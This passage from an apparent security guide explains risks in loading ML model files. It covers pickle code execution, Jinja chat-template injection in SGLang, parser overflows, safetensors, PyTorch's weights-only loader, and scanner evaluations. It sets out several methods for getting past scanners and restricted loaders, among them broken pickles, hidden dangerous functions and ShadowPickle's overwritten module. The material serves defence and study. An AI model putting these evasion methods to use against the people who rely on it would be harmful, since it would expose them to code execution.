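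Checking digests of the base model would not have prevented this either, because the harmful code was in a different repository. The attacker could have changed that code after the company reviewed the model and recorded its digests. Blocking the training job's internet access would have stopped the download.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, but Pluto Security found that the vulnerable code first appeared in version 4.56.0, in August 2025. Both give 5.3.0 as the fixed version. Hugging Face released it in March 2026, three months before the public disclosure. Vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads nearly three months after the release.

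Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions before the fix. The attack also required the optional `kernels` package, which had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The smaller number is a better guide to how many systems were exposed, but still a poor one, because automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2290* (2026) describes another flaw involving `trust_remote_code`, in version 5.2.0 of Transformers. It affected LightGlue, a model for matching points between images. When the library loaded one model inside another, it replaced the user's `trust_remote_code` setting with the value in the downloaded configuration, so the publisher could allow remote code to run even if the user had not.

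CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, describes a less serious flaw in *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026). In Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1, one function saved a model's custom Python file to a local cache before asking whether the user trusted the code. If the user refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed on disk, where a later load that the user trusted might use it. CERT/CC knew of no patch when it published the note on September 1, 2026, and advised users to check or clear the cache.

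Converting a model can be as dangerous as loading it. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers HuBERT convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes a conversion function in Transformers that ran text from a checkpoint as Python code. An engineer might convert an old model specifically to get rid of an unsafe format. The conversion should run in an isolated container without credentials.

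### Chat templates that run code

A chat template has to handle conversations of any length and sometimes optional parts, such as a list of tools, so model publishers write it in Jinja, a template language with loops, conditions and expressions. Jinja expressions can look up the attributes of Python objects. A template can follow a chain of attributes from a harmless object to Python's internals, and from there to a function that runs commands. Jinja has a sandbox that blocks the dangerous steps, but the program that renders the template must explicitly use it.

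The model server SGLang did not use the sandbox in one of its functions. The flaw, CVE-2026-5760, affected reranking, in which a model sorts documents by how relevant they are to a query. According to CERT/CC, an attack works like this:

1. An attacker publishes a GGUF file with a harmful chat template in its metadata.
2. An operator downloads the file and loads it in SGLang, and the template does nothing yet.
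3. Someone sends a request to the reranking address. SGLang renders the template, and the attacker's code runs with the server's permissions.

The delay makes this attack harder to catch than a malicious pickle. A company that loaded the model in an isolated container and watched for suspicious activity would see none. The pod would also pass its readiness probe.

An ordinary reranking request from any user, not just the attacker, would trigger the attack, so a server that only employees can reach is still at risk from a malicious publisher. CERT/CC considers the risk highest for servers whose reranking address is open to untrusted networks.

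CERT/CC recommends rendering templates with Jinja's `ImmutableSandboxedEnvironment`. SGLang's maintainers had not responded to CERT/CC when it published its note in April 2026. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists version 0.5.11 as the first fixed release, with the change merged nine days after the disclosure.

Other projects had made the same mistake. The Hacker News (2026) compares the flaw to one found in 2024 in `llama_cpp_python`, a Python package for running GGUF models, and to another that vLLM fixed in late 2025. Each project renders templates with its own code, so a fix in one does not protect the others. An engineer who adopts a new model server should check how it renders templates.

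The ticket classifier never uses its chat template, so the team can delete `chat_template.jinja` before signing the model. This removes the risk if somebody later loads the same folder in a server that renders templates.

### Memory errors in native parsers

A parser is the part of a program that reads a file format. Many model servers use parsers written in C or C++ for speed, but these languages don't automatically stop a program from writing outside the memory it has reserved. If a parser has a bug that lets this happen, an attacker can exploit it with a file that contains no code.

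Suppose a file's header describes a tensor with 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. That is 4,294,967,296 values, one more than the largest whole number that fits in 32 bits, so a parser that stores the count in 32 bits gets 0. It then reserves no memory for the values but still copies them in, overwriting whatever is next in memory.

Usually the program crashes, which is a serious problem for a service whose pods all load the same file. A skilled attacker may be able to choose values that overwrite something the program uses to determine which instruction to run next. That can let the attacker run arbitrary code, even though the file contains only numbers and text.

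This is much harder than writing a malicious pickle, which needs no flaw because pickle can run code by design. Here the attacker needs a flaw in the particular parser, and the exploit may work only on certain versions of the program. Operating systems also place code and data at unpredictable addresses to make such attacks less reliable.

A parser can avoid the mistake in the example by checking every size in the header against the file's actual length before reserving memory. Operators mostly depend on its developers to do this, so they need to update the model server even when the model hasn't changed.

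### How common pickle still is

Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular Hugging Face repositories, while Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3%. Both studies define a popular repository as one with about 1,000 downloads a month or more.

The main difference is the age of the repositories. Kellas and colleagues counted all 16,661 popular repositories that existed in March 2025, including years of older models that people still download. Qin and colleagues counted only the 10,023 created between July 2025 and June 2026, of which 929 used pickle, so their figure reflects publishers' recent choices.

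The two teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, which can mislead because pickle shares some extensions with other formats. Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 files that had suspicious extensions. Hugging Face's scanner had already processed 8,859 of them as pickles, and the researchers checked the rest in other ways, for example by trying to load PyTorch files in an isolated container. They ruled out 580 files, or about 6%, so relying on extensions alone probably explains little of the gap.

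The low figure for new repositories suggests that publishers are moving to safer formats. But neither study measured how pickle's share of popular models changed over time, so the figures don't show that it fell from 45% to 9% in about a year.

The older files will take a long time to disappear. In March 2025, repositories containing pickle files had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month. Many of them also had a safetensors copy, so downloading a repository did not always mean loading the pickle. But 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only as pickles. The most popular newer model that uses pickle, published by OpenAI, has 7.2 million downloads a month.

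Very few of these files are malicious. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier research that found 91 malicious models on Hugging Face in three months of monitoring. A company that refuses every pickle file will therefore have to reject or convert many harmless models. This would affect about one in eleven popular repositories if the company only wants models from the past year, but the share could be close to half if it depends on older ones.

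## Safer file formats and restricted loaders

One way to stop model files from running code is to store weights in a format that cannot hold instructions, such as safetensors. Another is to keep pickle but use a loader that blocks most function calls, such as PyTorch's weights-only loader. The ticket classifier's weights are already in safetensors, but many older models the company might want to use are available only as pickles.

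### A safetensors file, byte by byte

Hugging Face's *safetensors* specification is short. The first eight bytes of a file hold a number, N. The next N bytes are a JSON header that gives each tensor's name, data type, shape and position. Everything after the header is raw tensor data.

Suppose a file holds one tensor called `w`, with two rows and two columns of 32-bit floating-point numbers. The first row is 1 and 2, and the second is 3 and 4. The header could be:

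```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
```

This text takes up 57 bytes. The format allows spaces after it, and seven of them bring the header to 64 bytes, so the whole file is 88 bytes long:

| Bytes | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 64 bytes long |
| 8–64 | The JSON text above | One tensor, `w` |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces | Padding |
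| 72–75 | `00 00 80 3f` | 1.0 |
| 76–79 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |
| 80–83 | `00 00 40 40` | 3.0 |
| 84–87 | `00 00 80 40` | 4.0 |

The bytes are in hexadecimal, where 40 means 64, and each number starts with its least significant byte. The two values in `data_offsets` are offsets from the start of the data, at byte 72. The second is one past the tensor's last byte.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows an entry from the file for the language model GPT-2. A tensor of 768 32-bit numbers runs from offset 223,154,176 to 223,157,248, which is 3,072 bytes, or 4 bytes per number. The same page has a short program that fetches the first eight bytes of a file on the hub, then only the header, so an engineer can see what tensors a model contains before downloading the whole file.

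The parser's source code, on docs.rs, lists the errors it can raise. Together with the specification, they amount to these checks:

1. The file is long enough to hold the header it declares, and the header is no larger than 100 MB.
2. The header is valid text, starts with `{` and is valid JSON with no repeated names.
3. Each tensor's data starts where the previous tensor's data ended.
4. The tensor's shape and data type require exactly as many bytes as its offsets provide.
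5. The last tensor ends where the file ends.

For `w`, the fourth check multiplies 2 by 2 by 4 bytes and gets 16, which matches the offsets. If someone changed the shape to `[2,3]`, the tensor would need 24 bytes and the parser would reject the file.

The parser never looks up a function. A tensor's name is only a label, its data type must come from a fixed list, and an optional `__metadata__` entry can hold only text. If an attacker named a tensor `os.system`, after Python's function for running shell commands, the program would get an ordinary tensor with that name.

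An attacker would therefore need a bug in the parser, which is small. Hugging Face put its library at about 400 lines, compared with 210,000 for HDF5, an older scientific data format that Keras once used. The library is also written in Rust, which normally stops a program that tries to read past the end of an array.

### What auditors found in 2023

In March 2023, the research group EleutherAI hired the security company Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library. Two consultants spent a week on it. Their report, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings, none of high severity.

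The most notable one involved polyglots, which are files that are valid in two formats at once. The parser ignored anything after the last tensor, so an attacker could append a Keras model to a safetensors file. One program would then load the harmless weights while another loaded the Keras model. The auditors' PDF report is also a ZIP archive containing four example files. Hugging Face responded by adding the fifth check in the list above.

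Another finding was an overflow like the one in the earlier 65,536-by-65,536 example. With large enough dimensions, the multiplication in the fourth check came to 0, so the parser could accept a file with no data, and a program that then used the tensor would crash. The parser now detects such overflows.

The auditors also worried about headers that repeat a name. The official parser rejects them, but Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry, and a popular Go parser keeps the first. Two unofficial safetensors readers could therefore load different weights from the same file, and a digest or signature check would not reveal the difference. Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a binary header in the long term. Hugging Face kept JSON and documented the ban on repeated names, but warned in the specification that some parsers may not enforce it. A company that inspects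 files before loading them should do so with the parser its model server uses.

By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten findings. The unresolved finding was that the library accepts empty tensors, which PyTorch sometimes produces. For one of the nine, Hugging Face now states in the library's documentation that the parser does not check the numbers themselves, so a valid file can contain "not a number" values, which would make the classifier's scores meaningless.

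The format has hardly needed to change since then. In April 2026, it moved from Hugging Face to the PyTorch Foundation, an industry body that also hosts PyTorch. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it the default format for models on the hub, and reports work with PyTorch's developers to use it inside PyTorch.

### What a weights file leaves out

A safetensors file stores tensors but doesn't describe how to compute with them. The architecture, code, tokenizer and chat template come from elsewhere, and each still carries its own risks.

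The ticket classifier's weights cannot run code, but loading `labels.pkl` from the same folder can. The labels could go in the safetensors `__metadata__` entry instead, which can map the text "0" to "billing". A rule that models must use safetensors should therefore cover the whole artifact. The simplest version is for the release job to allow only a short list of file names, such as `config.json`, `tokenizer.json` and `model.safetensors`.

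### PyTorch's weights-only loader

PyTorch's weights-only loader lets users open many existing pickle files with less risk. It interprets the same opcodes as ordinary pickle, but restricts each file to an allowlist of functions and classes. The list covers tensors, simple types such as numbers and text, and a small set of PyTorch functions for rebuilding tensors.

Suppose a PyTorch file contains the opcodes that print `hello`. When the loader reaches the opcode that imports `print`, it stops with an error because the function isn't on the list, so the later opcode that would call `print` never runs.

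PyTorch 1.13 introduced this loader as an option, `weights_only=True`, and version 2.6 made it the default. The call `torch.load("model.pt")` is therefore unrestricted in server images that use an earlier version. A team that supports several versions should set the option explicitly.

OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) records a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a file run commands despite `weights_only=True`. Its severity score is 9.3 out of 10. The original advisory, OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation treated this setting as safe, so the flaw affected people who had used it as a precaution. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw.

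A second flaw followed in January 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a crafted file could corrupt the process's memory and possibly run code, again with the option on. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* attributes it to two missing checks. The loader did not check that the opcodes for setting dictionary entries were used only on dictionaries, or that the declared size of a tensor's storage matched the data in the file. The safetensors parser makes that size check for every tensor.

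PyTorch fixed this memory flaw in version 2.10.0, but Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* still lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable, including one based on 2.6.0. An engineer who installs PyTorch from the operating system's packages may therefore get a loader that is restricted by default but still has the flaw. Other attacks, such as ShadowPickle, can also get past the loader, so it makes sense to run it in a container with few permissions.

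### Harmless models that the loader refuses

An allowlist also blocks harmless files that import a function or class not on the list. To measure how often this happens, Kellas and colleagues took the 1,500 most popular of 4,553 Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. Without running the files, they traced which functions and classes each one would import and compared the results with PyTorch's default list. They could analyse 1,426 of the repositories.

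In 219 of these repositories (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that the loader refuses. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Only 36 functions and classes caused all the refusals, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Transformers.

PyTorch lets users add names to the list, but they have to work out for themselves which names are safe. Some libraries, such as the text-analysis library flair, switch the restricted loader off instead. Flair's fast English model for finding names of people and places has more than a million downloads, and flair's own function loads it with unrestricted pickle, whatever PyTorch's default is. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read the model's operations and flair's source code to establish that it was harmless, and few users would do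 that.

Before relying on the PyTorch default, an engineer should therefore search the installed libraries for `weights_only=False`.

### PickleBall's allowlist for each library

The same team built PickleBall, released in August 2025, to create allowlists automatically. It makes a separate list for each library and type of model, because a flair model needs different classes from an image model. The program that saved a model is rarely public, but the library's source code is public and defines what a normal model contains.

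Suppose the library in the earlier `__reduce__` example also has a `Model` class with one attribute, `weights`, of type `Tensor`. The function that rebuilds a `Tensor` is `read_weights_to_tensor`. PickleBall works through the classes like this:

1. It starts with `Model`, which has no `__reduce__` method. It permits files to import `Model`, then adds any subclasses and the types of the attributes to its queue. Here that means `Tensor`.
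2. It takes `Tensor` from the queue and finds the `__reduce__` method. It permits files to import and call `read_weights_to_tensor`, then looks at the types of that function's arguments.
3. The only argument is a file name, which is plain text, so the queue is empty and the analysis ends.

The result is a list of what a file may import and a list of what it may call. The first contains `Model` and `read_weights_to_tensor`, and the second contains only `read_weights_to_tensor`. `os.system` is on neither list, so a file may not import it.

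PickleBall enforces the lists with a modified version of Python's pickle module. When a file imports something unlisted, the loader substitutes a dummy object and raises a security error only if something later uses it. This helps because many models contain leftovers from training, such as optimiser settings, that aren't needed for predictions. PickleBall also prevents a file from renaming a class it may only import to make it look like a function it may call.

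Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious models and 252 harmless ones from 16 libraries. A harmless model passed only if it loaded and gave the same answer to a test input as it did with ordinary pickle. With PickleBall, 201 harmless models (79.8%) passed, while PyTorch's loader could load 157 (62.3%). Both rejected all the malicious models.

| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by PyTorch's loader | Loaded by PickleBall |
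|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other 11 libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

The two YOLO libraries account for 44 of PickleBall's 51 failures. Their models refer to the same class by different names, such as `yolov5.models.common.Conv` and `models.common.Conv`, and the list contains only one of them. PickleBall loaded 182 of the 189 models from other libraries, or 96%, so its overall success rate depends heavily on how many YOLO models are in the sample.

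The other seven failures had three causes. One flair model and three PyAnnote models used objects that a program had attached after creating the model, so the analysis of the class could not predict them. A fourth PyAnnote model needed a class that the library keeps only for old files. The two MeloTTS models loaded correctly but opened another pickle during inference, and that pickle called a function that was not on the list.

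On average, PickleBall increased pickle loading time by 2.62%. But the researchers compared it with a version of the pickle module written in Python, and most programs use a faster one written in C. The slowdown in practice is probably larger, though the median added time in the test was under half a millisecond. Creating a list took at most 30 seconds per library. Five of the 16 libraries also needed manual changes to their source code before PickleBall could analyse them, so operations teams can't yet simply switch it on.

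PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody had designed any of the 84 models to defeat it. Researchers had found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues built the other two to fool scanners. An attacker who knew the list of permitted functions could try a code-reuse attack, which calls those functions in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. The lists allow 61 to 64 functions, while the harmless models called between 2 and 11, so an attacker would have many unused ones to try. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack on PickleBall, but they don't rule one out.

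### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras and Skops both store a model's structure as JSON and present this as a safer alternative to pickle, but a code-reuse attack has worked against Keras. Keras has a `safe_mode` setting, on by default, that is meant to stop model files from running embedded Python code. Skops shows users any untrusted types in a file and loads it only if they approve them.

Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of both libraries and found six previously unknown flaws. Each let a model file run code of the attacker's choice:

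| Library | What went wrong | Record | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | The configuration could name any Python function as a layer | CVE-2025-1550 | Version 3.9 limits imports to trusted modules |
| Keras | A file could call Keras's own functions to turn safe mode off | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Imported objects must be of a kind that Keras saves, and some functions are blocked |
| Keras | Safe mode had no effect on files in the old HDF5 format | CVE-2025-9905 | Version 3.11.3 applies it to those files too |
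| Skops | A file could start from an approved object and reach Python's internals | CVE-2025-54413 | Version 0.12.0 checks the real object and shows users what the file accesses |
| Skops | The name that users approved was not the function that Skops called | CVE-2025-54412 | Version 0.12.0 requires the two to match |
| Skops | A function that creates model documentation silently switched to a pickle-based loader | CVE-2025-54886 | Version 0.13.0 needs the user's explicit permission |

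Keras's first fix meant that, after version 3.9, a file could import little besides Keras's own code, so Digregorio and colleagues looked for a way to attack through that code. They found an internal function that turns safe mode off, then used Keras's own loading function to open a second, unrestricted model. PickleBall's lists are narrower, but they rest on the same assumption that a library's own functions are harmless in any combination.

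The problem with Skops was that the library did something other than what users had approved. In one attack, the only type the user had to approve was `int`, Python's integer type, so even an expert would have approved it.

When the researchers reported the HDF5 problem, Google's security team declined to fix it, replied that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", and suggested that the name might be a poor choice. The Keras developers disagreed and fixed the problem themselves. Operators can reasonably leave safe mode on while running the loader with the precautions they would take without it.

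Many users will not have the fixes. Digregorio and colleagues found that, after Keras 3.9 came out, some Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had more downloads than most Keras 3 releases.

### A survey about names like "safe mode"

Digregorio and colleagues also tested whether such settings make people feel safer. They distributed a survey through social media and professional contacts without revealing that it was about security. Sixty-two people completed it, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of those, nine worked mainly in cybersecurity and 33 in machine learning or AI.

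Participants saw four short scripts that each loaded someone else's model. Two used Keras, with safe mode off and on, and two used PyTorch, with the weights-only option off and on. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each script and explained any discomfort.

| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Worried about code execution, off | Worried about code execution, on |
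|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort are too large to be due to chance. Four of the eight people who still worried about Keras with safe mode on were cybersecurity specialists. More than 90% of everyone else did not mention code execution as a concern. Of the 53, 39 said they would feel more comfortable if the model came from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

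Some of this extra comfort is justified, because both settings block the easiest attacks. The survey results also don't separate the effect of a setting's name from the effect of the protection behind it, because Keras and PyTorch differ in more than the names of their settings. Participants were also told that the weights-only script needs separate code for the model, which may have worried them. The exact averages mean little because there were so few participants and they were recruited informally.

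The PyTorch result with the option off is the most worrying. That script used unrestricted pickle, yet 25 of the 53 participants did not list code execution as a concern. A warning when the file loads would probably help these users more than a better name.

### Converting old models in quarantine

A company can avoid these loaders in production by converting each old model to safetensors once. But the conversion can run code from the original file. The 2023 auditors found that the conversion script supplied with safetensors loaded PyTorch files with unrestricted pickle. In response, Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt.

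Suppose the ticket team wants an older model that detects a ticket's language and comes only as a pickle. An engineer could convert it like this:

1. Download one pinned commit and record the digest of every file, without loading anything.
2. Start a disposable container with no network access, credentials or GPU. Give it a read-only copy of the model and one empty output folder.
3. Load the weights there and save them as safetensors.
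4. Run the old model on a fixed set of test tickets, save its scores as plain numbers, and destroy the container.
5. In a new container that has never opened the pickle, load the safetensors file, run the same tickets and compare the scores.
6. Copy only the safetensors file into the artifact store, with a configuration and tokenizer that somebody has reviewed.

The third step can be very short:

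```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("/in/model.pt", weights_only=True)
save_file(weights, "/out/model.safetensors")
```

This assumes that the file holds a simple dictionary of tensors. The restricted loader is worth trying first even in quarantine, since it would accept the models in about 85% of the repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. If it rejects the file, the engineer can load the file without restrictions, because the container has no secrets and no network connection. If the company has serious doubts about the publisher, a separate virtual machine is safer than a container that shares a kernel with other workloads.

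Everything in the output folder is still untrusted, because any malicious code in the pickle could have written extra files there or replaced the converted weights. The new container should accept only the file with the expected name, parse it with the official library, and check that the tensors have the names and shapes the architecture requires.

Comparing scores catches accidental errors, such as a missing tensor or a loss of precision. Small differences are normal if the two runs use different hardware or number formats, so the engineer should set a tolerance in advance. The comparison can't reliably detect sabotage, because malicious code in the first container could have altered both the weights and the saved scores. The company still has to test the converted model on its own labelled tickets, because conversion keeps whatever behaviour the publisher trained into the model.

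Some models take more work to convert. A flair model contains tensors and Python objects, such as lists of labels and settings, and safetensors can't store the objects. An engineer would have to write the objects to a JSON file and add code to the server that rebuilds the model from both files.

Once the converted model is in use, the team should delete the pickle from any folder that a service or a colleague might load from. Publishers often leave the old file beside the new one for compatibility, and a program with an outdated setting may still load the pickle.

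## Scanning model files before loading

A model scanner inspects a file before a service loads it and reports anything that looks dangerous. Unlike a restricted loader, it doesn't block the file by itself, so a reviewer can let an unusual but harmless model through. The ticket team could scan the older language-detection model, which comes only as a pickle, before opening it in quarantine.

Static scanners read a file without running it, while dynamic scanners run it in isolation and record what it does. DITTO, a context-aware scanner that Qin and colleagues published in October 2026, works out a pickle's behaviour without carrying out the dangerous steps.

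### Denylists and allowlists

A static scanner unpacks a model file, finds the pickles inside, reads their opcodes and checks the names they import against a list. ModelScan uses a denylist of dangerous names, such as `os.system`. Fickling uses an allowlist of safe names and flags everything else. PickleScan uses both kinds of list and marks any name on neither as suspicious. Hugging Face runs PickleScan on uploaded models, alongside several other scanners.

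The earlier file that prints `hello`, which PyTorch's allowlist stops, would get past a denylist that omits `print`.

Trail of Bits, which develops Fickling, argues for allowlists in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* because nobody can compile a denylist of every dangerous function in every Python library. It concluded from known attacks that a pickle is harmless if none of its imports can run code, get or set parts of objects, import other objects or start another deserialization.

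JFrog, which sells model scanning, prefers a well-maintained denylist. Its *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) warns that strict allowlists slow developers down and tempt them to switch the check off.

Fickling's accuracy depends heavily on which allowlist it uses. Trail of Bits built an allowlist for machine learning from the imports in 3,000 popular files. In the company's own test, Fickling with this list caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Qin and colleagues tested Fickling with its default list, which allows little more than built-in types such as `set`, and it flagged 99.5% of harmless models. An engineer who installs Fickling should check which list is active.

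### Running the file and watching it

A dynamic scanner loads the model in an isolated environment and records the system calls (requests to the operating system) that the loading process makes. Loading weights involves reading files and reserving memory. If the process also starts a shell, something is probably wrong, regardless of which function the pickle used to start it.

*ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tested a dynamic scanner called ModelTracer on 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless files. The scanner caught 2,681 of the malicious files and raised no false alarms, the best overall result of the five tools tested.

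ModelTracer also relies on a denylist of system calls. It can miss a payload that only reads a file and prints its contents, because harmless programs make the same calls. A payload can also check whether it is running in a virtual machine and do nothing if it is. ModelTracer missed a sample that combined this check with the researchers' stealthiest attack.

Dynamic scanning is also risky because it runs the attacker's code, which is why Qin and colleagues left ModelTracer out of their comparison. A dynamic scan needs a disposable machine with no credentials, and it can't detect code triggered only by a later event, such as the chat template that ran when SGLang received a reranking request.

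### When scanner and loader read a file differently

A static scanner has its own code for unpacking and reading model files. If that code behaves differently from the real loader, an attacker can make a file that the scanner can't read but the loader can.

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face whose pickle files were broken. The harmful code came first, and the data became invalid shortly afterwards. The scanner PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it stopped with an error. Python's loader runs each instruction as it reaches it, so the harmful code runs before the loader reaches the invalid data.

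ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle that wrote a short text file. Adding one invalid opcode just before the end made PickleScan miss the dangerous function, but loading the pickle still created the file. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to handle broken pickles.

JFrog later found three more flaws in PickleScan, each with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10:

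| Change to the malicious file | What PickleScan did | What happened on loading |
|---|---|---|
| A plain pickle has the extension `.bin` | Tried to read it as a PyTorch file and failed | PyTorch identified the format from the contents and loaded it |
| A checksum in the ZIP archive is wrong | Stopped with an error | PyTorch ignored the checksum and loaded it |
| The pickle imports an internal part of a listed module | Reported it as suspicious instead of dangerous | Python imported it and ran the code |

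PickleScan's maintainer fixed all three in version 0.0.31, in September 2025. The first two would have done little harm at a company that rejects any file whose scan fails. JFrog recommends this policy, which also protects against differences that nobody has found yet.

Liu, Meng and colleagues, in *The Art of Hide and Seek*, searched systematically for such differences in five machine-learning frameworks and found 22 combinations of archive and compression formats that lead to a pickle. PyTorch, for example, stopped saving models as tar archives in version 1.6 but can still load them. The researchers put the easily recognised `os.system` in each combination and tried four scanners. All four missed 19 of the 22.

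They also found nine ways to crash a scanner with a file that still loads, seven of which worked against all four scanners. Some came from a Python ZIP library that the scanners share, so running a second scanner may not help.

### Dangerous functions that are not on the list

Even if a scanner reads a file correctly, its denylist may be incomplete. Liu and colleagues built a tool called PickleCloak that searches Python libraries for functions that pass their input to a dangerous function. One such function is a helper in NumPy, a numerical library installed with most machine-learning software. The helper passes text to `eval`, which runs it as Python code, so a scanner that blocks `eval` but not the helper misses the attack.

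PickleCloak first looks for functions that pass their arguments to dangerous operations. A language model then writes a test for each candidate, and the tool runs the test to check whether the function can be used in an attack. With some manual work, the researchers found 133 such functions in Python's standard library, NumPy and two other common libraries. The best of the four scanners, Protect AI's online service, missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

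Protect AI has since blocked the functions that the researchers reported, but new bypasses keep appearing. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) describes a way to hide calls to `eval` from PickleScan versions before 1.0.1, and AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* covers another denylist bypass, which version 1.0.4 fixes.

PyTorch's weights-only loader blocked PickleCloak's attacks because the functions they use aren't on its allowlist. The researchers examined the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in December 2025 and found no sign of these techniques, but anyone can now copy them from the paper.

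### What ShadowPickle needs to work

An allowlist contains names, and an attacker may be able to change the code behind a name. Pradhan and colleagues did this with `collections.OrderedDict`, a type of dictionary in Python's standard library that PyTorch's weights-only loader permits. Their overwritten-module attack has three requirements:

1. The victim has installed a package from the attacker, perhaps because the model's page told them to install everything in its `requirements.txt`.
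2. The package has replaced the standard `collections` module with a copy in which `OrderedDict` runs any text it receives as code.
3. The victim loads the attacker's model in the same Python environment, and the model passes a command to `OrderedDict` as text.

To meet the second requirement, the attacker's copy of `collections` must overwrite the original or come earlier in Python's search order. Putting it in the folder for installed packages is not enough by itself, because Python normally looks in its standard library first.

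Pradhan and colleagues claim that this is the first attack to get past the weights-only loader. In their test, the loader accepted 961 of 1,000 malicious models. It rejected the other 39 only because of where the payload was in the file, and moving the payload earlier made the loader accept those too.

The claim therefore holds only in an environment the attacker has already changed. Anyone who can replace `collections` can run code in every program that imports it, including PyTorch, without a malicious model. Liu and colleagues object to a related attack on similar grounds, because a model file alone can't install packages. ShadowPickle's main advantage is concealment, because the package contains only a small change and the harmful command arrives later in a model that most scanners pass.

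The ticket company's model server is fairly safe from this attack, because its image already contains every package it needs and nothing installs more when a new model arrives. A data scientist who follows a model's installation instructions in a notebook is more exposed.

ShadowPickle has two other versions. One imports a package that can run commands, and the other imports a Python file supplied with the model. Both work only if the victim turns off the weights-only setting.

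Pradhan and colleagues report that the overwritten-module attack has a 63% evasion rate. Their abstract mentions ten scanners, but this figure covers only the five tools they ran themselves, one of which is PyTorch's loader:

| Tool | Malicious models flagged, of 1,000 | Harmless models flagged, of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 1,000 | 2,834 |
| PyTorch's weights-only loader | 39 | 54 |
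| ModelTracer | 821 | 0 |

Together the tools flagged 1,860 of 5,000 attempts (37.2%). The other five scanners run on Hugging Face. The researchers uploaded only a few samples there, and all five scanners missed the overwritten-module attack.

The 63% average is a poor guide to any one company's risk. A company that relies on PickleScan would miss all of these files, while one that uses ModelTracer would miss 18% of them. Fickling's perfect score means little because it also flagged 94% of the harmless models.

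The researchers changed PyTorch's loader to check where each standard module came from and to refuse the model if any came from the folder for installed packages. The modified loader blocked all 1,000 malicious models without adding false alarms. An attacker's package that has already run code in the process could probably interfere with this check, so controlling which packages get installed is safer.

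### How DITTO examines a pickle

DITTO was designed to fix two weaknesses of static scanners: they unpack files differently from the real loader, and they judge a function by its name alone. It scans a PyTorch model in four steps:

1. It calls PyTorch's own loading function, which unpacks the file as usual, but intercepts the pickle before Python runs it.
2. It steps through the opcodes. It carries out the routine ones, but replaces any import, call or change that involves a name outside PyTorch's allowlist with a placeholder that records what would have happened.
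3. It keeps only the recorded steps that lead to something potentially dangerous. On average, this cuts 2,995 steps to 404.
4. It gives those steps to a language model, which decides whether they look like ordinary model loading or an attack.

The last step helps with functions such as `getattr`, which looks up part of an object by name. The other static scanners flag `getattr` because attackers can use it to reach dangerous functions. The image model YOLO11 uses it to find the method that runs one of its own layers, and DITTO correctly treats this as harmless. In one malicious model from Hugging Face, DITTO reduced 258 steps to two, which showed `eval` running code from the file.

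Following the steps in order also exposes a trick that Qin and colleagues found. A pickle can refer to a function by a number, which Python looks up in a table. An attacker's file can first change the table so that a harmless-looking number leads to `os.system`. ModelScan missed both of the researchers' test files, and Fickling crashed. PickleScan flagged them only because it didn't recognise the module that holds the table.

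### DITTO's test results

Qin and colleagues tested four scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models:

| Scanner | Files scanned | False alarms | Malicious files missed | F1 | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 | 4.21 |

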